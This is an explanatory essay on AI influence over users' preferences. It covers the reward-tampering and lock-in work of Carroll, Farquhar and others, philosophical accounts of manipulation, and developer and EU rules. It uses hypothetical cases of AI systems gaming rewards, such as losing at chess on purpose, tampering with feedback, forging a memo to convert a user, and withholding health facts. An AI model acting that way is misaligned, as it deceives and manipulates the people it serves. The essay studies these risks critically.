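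An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its side. If it plays white, it earns a point if white wins. If it plays black, it earns a point if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards attached to the two sides. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

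An uninfluenceable process for Bob would need some fact about what he wants that talking to the AI cannot change. One such fact is his evaluation before the first conversation, which initial reward uses as its standard. Another is the evaluation he would have reached without the AI, which natural-shifts reward uses.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalised several of these ideas. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The paper's method rewards an AI only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. The designer chooses a default course of action and estimates how the person's beliefs would develop under it. Training then calculates the reward for every other action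 as if the beliefs had developed the same way.

In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The agent earns 10 if it pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, and 1 if it goes the long way round. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent trained by the new method scores each option as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a chatbot trained this way would have no incentive to convert Bob, but if his brother had converted him first, it could cater to his new tastes.

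An AI can still influence users after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore makes an AI safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability and admit is hard to prove.

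### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed, and to train against those changes. They fitted a model to records of what simulated users saw and chose, and used it to forecast how preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compared each recommender's choices with the users' initial preferences and with the preferences the users would have developed if items had been recommended at random, which they used as a stand-in for natural change.

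The penalised recommender's training objective gave equal weight to how well the chosen items suited users' current, initial and natural preferences. This discourages a recommender from leading people towards items they would like only after their preferences had changed.

In the simulation, users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users away from their initial preferences and toward one set of these more predictable ones. A recommender trained only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated histories, with small rounding differences in the totals.

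| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-term, penalised, trained on the predictive model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Judged by users' original preferences, the unpenalised long-term recommender's choices had slightly negative total value. The penalty made the total positive but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might not consider small. The higher total is unsurprising, because the penalised recommender was trained to increase it. The last row is more informative, because it shows that a developer could get most of the benefit by training on predicted users, without first exposing real ones to a manipulative system.

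No real people took part, and the researchers deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation. They also assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices. They describe both standards as provisional, and warn that a system that maximised only closeness to initial preferences would try to stop people from changing.

### Lock-in

Suppose the AI first meets Bob when he is already a believer. Under initial reward, believer Bob scores every step, so the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories for ever. If he loses his belief, the AI gets a higher score by converting him back, even if natural Bob would object. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term others use for whole societies that become stuck with one set of values.

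The rule that protected natural Bob now keeps him a believer, and the only difference is when the developer recorded his evaluation. His first recorded judgement came before this AI influenced him, but it may not have been free of influence, because another person or an earlier chatbot may have converted him the week before.

Lock-in can also prevent people from finding out what they like. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player cares about the score and about delivering finished dishes, but has no interest in handling onions. Doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. A robot partner trained on the player's initial preferences would therefore have an incentive to stop the player from putting onions in a pot, even when adding them would raise the score, because the player might come to like handling them.

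Charlie's case is closer to what chatbot developers do. He uses a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward function from his present preferences and train the chatbot to earn high long-term reward under that function. Charlie starts out endorsing some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. This undermines much of the reason for seeing a therapist, which people often do because they suspect that their present way of judging things is part of the problem.

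Natural-shifts reward would help Charlie if he would have begun to question his thinking without the chatbot. But if only good therapy would have led him to question it, the baseline Charlie who supplies the scores would not have improved, and the chatbot would again favour his old patterns. Carroll and colleagues describe this as giving up on helping people improve beyond their natural course.

If Bob is already a believer, natural-shifts reward gives a better result, at least in the model. One idle step would return him to his natural state, so his preferences as a believer are used to score only the first step. The AI shows him conspiracy theories once more and then leaves him alone. But if it makes a new plan at every step, starting from Bob's current state, it repeats that first step each time and keeps him a believer indefinitely.

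### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek. His one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

Under initial reward, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because every step is scored by the preferences he had when he was ambitious. After the push, Derek himself scores each step at −10. Natural-shifts reward gives the same answer, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone. Under real-time reward, which favoured converting Bob, the assistant should not influence Derek.

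Derek's case shows that a system that ignores later evaluations can still have reason to change them. The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart itself, but the best way to serve his first evaluation is to make him a poet, and being a poet changes him. We could change the dynamics of the example to make his later misery as great as we liked, and the assistant's policy would stay the same.

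Sometimes an AI gets a person what they originally wanted by changing the person. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can get him to aim for three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted. But by his new standard he is falling short and worried about it, and he scores the result at −5, compared with −1 before the AI intervened.

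A defender could say that Derek got what he asked for. He knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and a friend who encouraged him to start writing would have done nothing wrong. This seems right about starting, but it is a much less convincing reason to keep pushing him for years after he has come to hate the work.

The ordinary practice of consent, which seemed to favour the earlier self, separates these two stages. People consent before an act, but they can usually withdraw their consent while it is under way. A patient who agreed to a course of treatment in March may stop it in May. So the practice supports respecting natural Bob's refusal, but it doesn't support an assistant that treats Derek's original request as permanent. It gives the earlier self the power to forbid, but not the stronger power to set the AI's goal permanently.

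A power only to forbid influence would also avoid the worst of Bob's lock-in. Believer Bob could refuse attempts to talk him out of his views, but his earlier judgement would not oblige the AI to keep converting him. Rules that forbid or limit influence more generally are a separate proposal and have their own drawbacks.

### Asking again

A natural repair is to update the standard by regularly asking people what they want now. Once Derek is an unhappy poet, his new answer replaces the old one and the assistant stops pushing him. The repair also helps in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, where a reader enjoys sensational headlines at first and then becomes disillusioned. A system that followed initial reward would keep supplying clickbait because of the reader's early enthusiasm, while the disillusioned reader's new answer would bring back ordinary news.

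Asking Bob again does not help once he is locked in. If the AI has kept him a believer, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories, and the developer will record this as his current preference. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that when a reward model is retrained, the person may repeat the preference that the system has been maintaining.

Derek and Bob differ in whether the change leaves them dissatisfied. Asking people repeatedly can reveal influence they come to dislike, but it misses influence they come to like. Each new answer is the later judgement for the period just ended and the earlier judgement for the next one. After the first round, the AI has already influenced the person who answers.

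The incentive to change people can also return. If the AI takes the next round of questions into account when it plans, it may gain by shaping the answers in advance, which is feedback tampering. A designer can prevent this by having the AI plan as if today's answer will never change. But side effects can still accumulate between rounds, as they did in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, and after each small change the user may approve the next one.

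Developers could make the answers more trustworthy by asking users after a break from the system, or by keeping each user's original answer and looking into large changes from it. A change would not show that anything had gone wrong, since people also change their views when they learn something, so someone would still have to find out why the answer had changed.

### Whose influence is in the baseline?

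Natural-shifts reward scores the AI by the preferences the person would have developed without it, including any that other influences would have produced. If Bob's brother would have converted him to conspiracy theories, the AI is scored from then on by the preferences Bob would have as a believer, and it does best by showing him conspiracy theories. The same is true if the influence would have come from an advertiser, a group of friends or a rival company's chatbot. If several companies each used this rule, each could treat the others' influence on a user as part of that user's natural development.

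Researchers have noticed that any practical baseline is far from free of influence. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues say that the ideal baseline would be how people's preferences would develop if they could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how those preferences changed. Nobody can collect such data, so they used random recommendations instead. These remove the recommender's strategy but still reflect the catalogue. If most of the videos on a platform promote one diet, a random selection will promote it too.

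Studies of social media have used other baselines, including posts in reverse chronological order, a competing recommender, and no platform. Developers would reach a different conclusion with each about how a user would naturally have changed, and so would hold the AI to a different standard. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system, so developers would also have to estimate the baseline from other people, many of whom have used similar systems.

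A defender can reply that the baseline was never meant to be free of other people's influence, because the company is responsible for what its own system does to Bob, not for what his brother does. This is a reasonable way to decide whether the company has wronged Bob, and it explains why the company should not convert him even if someone else would have. But it is a poor reason to judge what is good for Bob by the views his brother would have given him.

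The problem also applies to initial reward. Natural Bob's opinions came from parents, newspapers and friends, and perhaps from years of talking to other AI systems. The earlier self still has an advantage over the later one in judging this influence, because the influence did not produce it. That advantage is strongest for a new user who has considered the matter and refused, as Bob has, and it weakens the longer the user spends with the system.

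## The view that it depends on how the change came about

The rule uses only how Bob's earlier and later selves score what the AI does, whichever self the developer favours. Carroll and colleagues argue that no rule based only on such scores can be right in general. Their argument is based on the example of Diana, the tired woman on the couch whose AI trainer can nudge her to work out.

### Why scores cannot separate Bob from Diana

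Diana's case has the same transitions and scores as Bob's, so any rule based only on these must recommend the same policy for both. If it is right to nudge Diana but not Bob, that policy is wrong for one of them.

Carroll and colleagues concede that a designer who expected to meet only these two people could write down an answer for each. But a system that picks posts for a social network affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics with almost everything it shows, and nobody can write a rule in advance for each effect.

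The argument depends on opposite verdicts about Bob and Diana, which Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument. When they grade the policies that different objectives produce, they rate influencing Bob as undesirable, nudging Diana as hard to assess, and leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable. By those grades, an AI that never influenced anyone would pass in both cases.

A clearer example gives the assumption more support. A climber with altitude sickness wants to sit down in the snow, and tells the AI guide on her watch to be quiet. If it keeps urging her downhill, her head clears, and she then wants it to keep urging her even if she becomes confused again. If it stops, she sits down and the confusion returns. If she is given the same scores as Bob, her case has the same structure as his, yet hardly anyone would leave her in the snow.

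The model leaves out facts that distinguish these cases, such as the lack of oxygen, but Carroll and colleagues point out that measuring people's evaluations more accurately might not help. If scores from different people, or from different selves of one person, have no common scale, even accurate scores could be the same in two cases that call for opposite treatment.

That is a good reply to a designer who hopes to capture everything in people's ratings, but it is less convincing against someone who looks elsewhere for the missing facts. A developer can learn from the logs whether the system forged a document or sent forty notifications in an evening, without asking Bob to rate anything. People who think harm depends on how the change came about want to judge the AI by facts like these.

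The climber's case also shows a limit of their view. Her guide might use exactly the same words as Diana's trainer. The state she is in justifies ignoring her request, and that is a fact about her judgement, not about the guide's methods.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann develops the process view for AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are problematic, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they develop. Ammann concludes, both there and in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, that AI systems should not cause value change illegitimately or prevent legitimate value change.

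Legitimacy here concerns how a change comes about, not whether its result is good. Similarly, a voter can accept that an election was fair and still think the wrong party won. Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects jazz has something he can't yet hear, so he spends weeks going to concerts and listening closely until he can hear it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley starts with no opinion about jazz but becomes obsessed after a recommender system supplies a steady stream of jazz videos for a few weeks.

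Since all three now love the same music, the result can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling and Daniel's is not. Ammann explains the difference by pointing out that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time, while the cult took most of that control away from Elsa. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, the company had its own commercial reasons for what it showed, and such feeds can encourage compulsive use.

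Bob's refusal matters on Ammann's view because an AI that goes ahead anyway takes away his control over the process, whereas on the earlier-self view it matters because natural Bob's evaluations are the standard for judging everything that follows. If Bob had instead asked for the best case for a conspiracy theory, read it along with the replies and been persuaded, he would be closer to Daniel, even though he might end up with the same opinions as the Bob who refused.

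Diana's case depends on how she came to have a trainer, which the model doesn't include. The nudges are part of a process that she runs if she installed the trainer, chose when it should nudge her and can turn it off, but probably not if her employer installed it.

The second part of Ammann's conclusion is about lock-in. Charlie's therapy chatbot encourages the unhealthy patterns of thought he started with. It never gives him a new value, but it may still do something illegitimate by preventing him from questioning his old ones.

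However, self-direction is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. The freedom to stop protects only people who still want to stop, and Converted Bob may not want to because the first few conversations removed his reason for stopping. Some worthwhile changes are also dangerous to interrupt, as with certain courses of medication. Anyone who insists on the ability to turn back must either give up some of these changes or accept consent at the start as a substitute.

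### Four accounts of manipulation

Developers who want to forbid illegitimate influence need a more specific term for it, and the usual one is manipulation. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons, and from coercion, which works by removing acceptable alternatives, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts by whether they define manipulation as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

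Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message changes what viewers buy before they have thought about it. Strictly understood, the definition covers very little of what a chatbot does, because users read the chatbot's words and think about them. A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulative, is too broad because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to a job interview.

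Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defend a narrower view, on which manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if they are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting them. People can allow for an influence, such as a salesman's enthusiasm, only if they have noticed it.

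Susser and colleagues wrote mainly about targeted advertising, but their reasons for worrying about software apply at least as well to AI assistants. Data about individuals reveals their particular weaknesses, a digital service can adapt to each user, and people stop noticing a tool once they are used to it.

The standard objection is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips seem manipulative even though their targets usually notice them. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the person applying the pressure tried to hide a strategy and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is hard to believe when a teenager asks for a new phone every evening for a month.

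On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its object, or close attention to something that hardly matters. Iago leads Othello into all three.

Philosophers disagree about whether the state must really be faulty or only seem faulty to the manipulator. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the second view the most influential account of manipulation, but argues that it fails. The difference matters for AI because a model might mislead Bob without internally representing anything it told him as false. Bob would then hold a faulty belief, but on the second view nobody would have manipulated him.

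The pressure account covers the cases that the other accounts miss. In one of its standard examples, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient takes it to avoid that. The doctor hasn't lied to the patient or forced them, but has made it awkward to refuse. A companion chatbot that acted hurt whenever its user tried to log off would apply similar pressure.

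The accounts would probably give the verdicts below on three versions of the familiar cases. Alice's assistant soothes her worries, and she doesn't know that training rewarded it for keeping her satisfied. Diana's trainer nags her openly until she gets up. Bob's AI shows him only accurate articles but leaves out every one that counts against the theory.

| Manipulation is | Alice, soothed | Diana, nagged | Bob, shown selected truths |
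|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing conscious reasoning | Probably | No | No, because he reasons from what he sees |
| Trickery | Yes, if her health gives her good reason to worry | No, unless the nagging exaggerates | Yes, if the selection misleads him |
| Pressure | No | Yes, if refusing becomes a burden | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if somebody intended it | No | Yes, if he can't easily tell what is missing |

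No row matches the verdicts most people would give in all three columns, which is one reason some philosophers combine the accounts. Noggle suggests that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is acting against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will cover every case, and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees. This may not matter much to a developer, who can forbid forged evidence and feigned distress without first deciding what they have in common.

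A bigger difficulty is that several of these accounts require a manipulator who intends to manipulate, and perhaps nobody intended to manipulate Alice. The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed an account that doesn't require this intention. In his account, manipulators are negligent because they try to get people to do, think or feel something without regard to whether their method reveals any reason to do so. This closely fits Alice's assistant, because training rewarded whatever left her satisfied, whether or not it gave her a reason to be.

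### Does manipulation make the new view someone else's?

People can benefit from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a man who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems right to do it if nothing else will work, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. Most philosophers conclude that manipulation isn't always wrong, though many think there is usually a moral reason against it.

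Susser and colleagues say that objection concerns the process of deciding. They ask readers to imagine that a bad habit they had fought all their lives disappeared overnight. You would be pleased, but you might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed you. They think that even well-meant manipulation harms people in this way, by making them opaque to themselves, although a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm. If so, Alice's contentment doesn't remove her complaint against the assistant, and better health wouldn't entirely remove it either.

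They also hold that manipulation violates autonomy, by which they mean the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. If Klenk and Hancock are right, proof that a chatbot manipulated Bob would not show that his new opinions aren't really his. Showing that would require a separate account of what makes an opinion or a desire a person's own.

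The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in 1971. People have desires about what to do, and also about which of those desires should move them. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wishes it did not govern what he does. The other is glad of it and would try to renew it if it faded. The second addict's craving is his own in a way the first's is not, because he endorses being moved by it.

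Such a higher-order desire is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences as one of four layers of preference, above short-term wants and practical goals and below abstract values.

Diana and Bob may differ in their meta-preferences, even though their scores don't distinguish them. Lying on the couch, Diana might well wish she felt like exercising. If so, the nudge helps her towards a desire she already endorses. Natural Bob has no wish to feel drawn to conspiracy theories.

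Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such attitudes only indirectly. Its reward functions score the AI's actions, but not a person's change from one cognitive state to another. Natural Bob therefore gives the same −100 to the first batch of conspiracy theories, which converts him, and to the tenth, which only caters to a taste he has already acquired. If he could score the change itself, he might give the first batch −1,000 and the later ones −5. Carroll and colleagues think that extending the model along these lines could capture personal autonomy and the legitimacy of influence more clearly.

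The extension would leave open whose meta-preferences to use. Converted Bob may be proud of his suspicion and want to be the sort of person who has it, in which case the desire is his own by Frankfurt's standard. An AI that can give people a desire may also be able to make them approve of it. Asking whether Bob endorses his approval doesn't help, because the AI might have changed that too. Frankfurt accepted this consequence and held that it does not matter how someone came to identify with a desire. Anyone who was already worried about Bob will find that hard to accept.

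In work that began in 1991, the philosopher John Christman responded by taking the desire's history into account. On his account, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. He also requires that nothing disabled her ability to reflect on the process, and that her reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

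Under this account, people can keep most of what upbringing and friendship have given them, because they seldom find anything in it to resist. Bob's conversion is also clearly wrong under this account, because he resisted it by telling the AI to leave him alone. A user who never thought about the matter beforehand is a harder case, because the verdict depends entirely on what she would have said if she had noticed what was happening.

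### Asking again after disclosure

A developer can put that hypothetical question to the user directly, by telling her how the change came about and asking whether she still approves of it. Alice would learn what her assistant had been rewarded for in training. If she were angry, her earlier contentment would seem a poor guide to whether the influence had harmed her. If she didn't mind and said that she had needed to worry less, her contentment would be stronger evidence than before that it hadn't.

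A user's approval is better evidence that the influence was harmless if the user still approves after learning how the AI influenced them, because the approval then covers the method as well as the result. Experiments could test whether many people do change their minds when they learn that an AI misled them.

But under the disclosure test, Bob judges the process by standards that the process may have changed. Suppose the AI converted him with a forged memo. Natural Bob would call that a disgraceful trick. Converted Bob thinks that powerful people hide the truth and that ordinary methods can't expose them, so he may regard the forgery as a rough but necessary way to wake someone up. He would then approve of the process while knowing everything about how he changed. The AI need not have intended to change his view of forgery, because the theory it taught him contains a justification for it.

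To avoid this, a developer could ask people beforehand which methods of influence they accept. Natural Bob might allow arguments and evidence but rule out forgery and flattery. This gives the earlier self less authority than initial reward does, because Bob decides only how his opinions may change and not what they will become. It seems the most promising use of meta-preferences, but it fails if people are first asked too late. If Bob was already a believer when he met the AI, he might allow forgery from the start.

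Selective truths pose a different problem, because there may be no discreditable method to disclose. Suppose an AI changes Bob's mind by showing him twenty accurate articles and leaving out thirty others. If he is told only that he read twenty accurate articles, he may well still approve of the change, but he has learned very little about why he changed his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that even purely informational nudges could manipulate people through the choice of what to present. Its example is nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste.

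No teacher or chatbot can present everything, so all persuasion involves selection. A developer must therefore decide which omissions Bob should hear about, and the natural answer is the ones that would matter to someone trying to find out whether the theory is true. But telling a fair summary from a misleading one requires knowing a good deal about the evidence, so the developer can no longer judge the process without taking a view on the subject.

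The wording of the disclosure can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people form many preferences while answering questions about them, so asking about a preference can influence it. In one well-known experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the probabilities were the same. A company will probably hear more approval if it tells Alice that her assistant "helped you worry less" than if it tells her that the assistant "learned to stop mentioning your health", even though both descriptions are accurate.

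People can also make mistakes in the other direction. Rejecting the process doesn't always give them a reason to give up its result, especially when the result is a belief they can now check for themselves. A man who learned arithmetic from a cruel teacher may condemn everything about the lessons, but he has no reason to doubt that seven times eight is fifty-six.

Before the AI influences anyone, the developer can apply a related test by asking whether the influence would still work if the AI announced what it was doing. Diana might still get off the couch if the AI told her, "I'm reminding you to exercise because you usually feel better afterwards." But telling Bob "I forged this memo to convince you" would ruin the forgery, and telling him "I'm showing you only one side" would at least put him on his guard. Bob's opinions about forgery after his conversion don't affect the result, because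 the test is about how the influence works, not whether he approves of it.

The weakness of this test is that pressure often works in the open, so a trainer that wore Diana down with constant messages might pass. Telling people that something is manipulating them may not be enough to protect them either. Susser and colleagues think people would also need to know who was manipulating them, by what strategy and why.

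### What people ask for

Asking people in advance how an AI may influence them is practical only if they have views on the matter. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey had asked them to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI language model should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recorded which values each answer mentioned and whether the respondent wanted or rejected them. Respondents rejected influence more often than any other trait, with 18 per cent against it.

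That percentage is of all 1,500 respondents, but only 282 of them raised the subject of influence. Of those, 265 (about 94 per cent) opposed an AI that influences people, 12 wanted one, and 5 gave mixed or unclear answers. Nobody asked the other 1,218 about influence, so their silence on it doesn't show that they would accept it.

The category is also broader than its name, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used it for objections to a biased AI as well as to one that tries to change users' opinions. Some respondents wanted the AI to leave decisions to them. Others wanted it to be neutral but disagreed about the direction of its bias, with complaints about Western, left-wing and right-wing slants. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers reached only moderate agreement across the categories, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

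The answers are still useful evidence of meta-preferences, because they describe general principles rather than reactions to a particular change. Some respondents objected to influence in any direction, which neither outcome scores nor satisfaction ratings would reveal. Many attached conditions to their instructions, such as "unless explicitly requested". A rule with that condition could treat Diana differently from Bob if she had asked for a trainer and he had asked for nothing.

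### Rules from developers and the European Union

Two leading developers have written limits on influence into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, focuses on methods. Claude may try to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also counts selective emphasis as a way to create a false impression, so accuracy alone would not make the twenty articles acceptable.

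The constitution includes something close to the announcement test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. For users' dependence on Claude, Anthropic instead accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This again raises the question of which self does the reflecting, since the contented Alice might endorse many things that the earlier Alice would not.

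The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on purpose. They forbid an assistant to steer users to pursue its own agenda. Steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and emphasising some viewpoints while leaving out others. This would rule out a model that converted Bob because it favoured the theory. Alice's assistant is harder to classify, because it has no cause to promote and soothes her only because training rewarded the habit. If it also kept quiet about the risk to her health, the clearer objection would be that it broke the rule against hiding relevant facts.

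Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is a legal prohibition, and it is narrower than either company's rules. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
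- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition compares what people did with what they would have done otherwise, much as the do-nothing baseline does. None of the conditions is about whether people are grateful afterwards, so Bob's approval after his conversion would not in itself be a defence.

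The prohibition protects decisions, however, and a change of belief is not yet a decision. The last two conditions may well not be met if the forged memo leaves Bob with a false theory and a new hobby, but they probably are if it leads him to stop taking his heart medicine. Alice's poor diet might be harmful enough to count, but a court would first have to decide whether an assistant that merely learned what satisfied her was using a "purposefully" manipulative technique. In both cases, the court would also have to judge how much harm had been done, whatever Bob and Alice now said about it.

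## The view that it depends on whether the user ends up right and better off

Suppose one chatbot talks Bob into a false conspiracy theory and another talks his neighbour out of it. Both conversations are calm and friendly, and both men are grateful afterwards. Most people would object to the first conversation and welcome the second. The obvious explanation is that only the neighbour ends up right, since the men's gratitude and the chatbots' manner are the same in both cases.

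The main argument for judging influence by whether it leaves people right and better off is that people act on their beliefs, so a false belief can stop them from getting what they want. Suppose an AI falsely convinces Bob that drug companies are hiding the dangers of a common heart medicine, and he stops taking his. He still wants to see his grandchildren grow up. He is sincerely glad that the AI warned him, but his approval doesn't make him any safer, and it comes from the same false belief that led him to stop taking the medicine.

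The view also separates Bob from Diana without using their scores. Exercise is probably good for Diana, and the climber with altitude sickness is in danger, so both may be better off if the AI keeps pestering them.

Bob's approval counts for even less when other people are harmed. He might persuade his sister to stop her medicine too, or harass a pharmacist who he thinks is part of the plot. Although Bob can perhaps forgive the AI for what it did to him, he can't forgive it on their behalf. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who finds wearing a mask inconvenient but would make another person severely ill by not wearing one. They think the other person's preference should count for more. A rule based only on Bob's earlier or later evaluations includes such harm only if Bob cares about it.

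Being right and being better off don't always go together. Bob might adopt a false but harmless theory about the moon landings and make several friends through it, while a patient might learn an accurate prognosis from a chatbot and be miserable for the months she has left. Someone who cares only about truth would object to the first case and accept the second, and someone who cares only about welfare might do the reverse. The view is easiest to defend when both standards give the same answer, as in the case of Bob's heart medicine.

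### Scoring outcomes by correct beliefs

Carroll and colleagues mention a technical version of the view. Instead of combining beliefs and preferences, as their own model does, a designer could try to model beliefs separately and score every outcome as the person would with correct beliefs. Write v for Bob's values and b* for correct beliefs. The AI then maximises the expected value of this total:

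- **Correct-belief reward:** the sum over all steps of R_(v, b*)(step t)

Suppose Bob's values never change. He always wants to know about real plots and always hates being fooled, so natural Bob's scores are right if there is no plot, and influenced Bob's are right if there is one. If the theory is false, the AI scores inaction at 10 and influence at −100 on every step, even when Bob believes it. The AI therefore has no reason to convert him, or to keep him a believer if he was one when they met. Initial reward's main failure was that it did give the AI a reason to keep him a believer.

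If the theory is true, the scores become −100 for inaction and 100 for influence, and the AI should show Bob the material even though he has asked it not to. Some people will see this as a strength of the view, since Bob would learn about a real plot, while others will think he is entitled to remain ignorant of it.

Often nobody is certain whether the theory is true. The calculation is then the same as under natural-shifts reward, except that it uses the probability that the theory is true instead of the probability that Bob would have come to believe it. Influencing Bob again has the higher expected reward when that probability is above about 35 per cent, so at 40 per cent the AI would convince Bob of a theory that is probably false. This happens partly because the AI has only two actions in the model, and neither would leave Bob 40 per cent confident. A usable version of the rule would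 have to define correct beliefs as those held with the confidence that the evidence supports, and let the AI show Bob the evidence on both sides.

Scoring outcomes by how a person would judge them if correctly informed doesn't guarantee that the person will be correctly informed. Suppose Alice's assistant frightens her into a good diet by telling her that one more hamburger could kill her. If she were correctly informed, she would rate her improved health highly, so the lie would raise the score unless she minded it more than she valued the improvement. A designer who wants to rule out such lies must either reward accurate beliefs for their own sake or restrict the assistant's methods.

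The designer must also specify v to apply the rule. If the AI has changed both Bob's beliefs and his values, the designer must still choose between his earlier and later values.

### Ideal observers and extrapolated volition

People with accurate beliefs can still panic, reason badly or fail to imagine what an outcome would be like. Several writers have therefore proposed judging things as a much better-placed person would. Carroll and colleagues discuss three of them:

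- **Roderick Firth** (1952) proposed an ideal observer who knows everything and can vividly perceive everything.
- **Richard Brandt** (1959) described a more human observer, who is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm but otherwise normal. Brandt later applied a similar idea to people's own desires, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.
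- **Eliezer Yudkowsky** (2004) proposed that AI should aim at our "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

These proposals treat harm to others differently. An impartial observer would count the pharmacist's interests as much as Bob's. A standard based on Bob's own informed desires might give them less weight, because a cruel man who learned all the facts might remain cruel. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns humanity's shared wishes, but Carroll and colleagues apply the same idea to one person.

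Carroll and colleagues classify all such proposals as *privileged reward*. The designer picks one evaluation, θ*, as the correct one and uses it to score everything:

- **Privileged reward:** the sum over all steps of R_θ*(step t)

The formula leaves open which evaluation is correct, and the best policy depends almost entirely on that choice.

| Person | If the designer privileges | The AI should |
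|---|---|---|
| Bob | Natural Bob | Leave him alone |
| Bob | Influenced Bob | Always show him conspiracy theories |
| Derek | Derek with his ambition to write | Push him into poetry |
| Derek | Derek as an unhappy poet | Leave him alone |
| Diana | Tired Diana | Leave her alone |
| Diana | Energised Diana | Nudge her |

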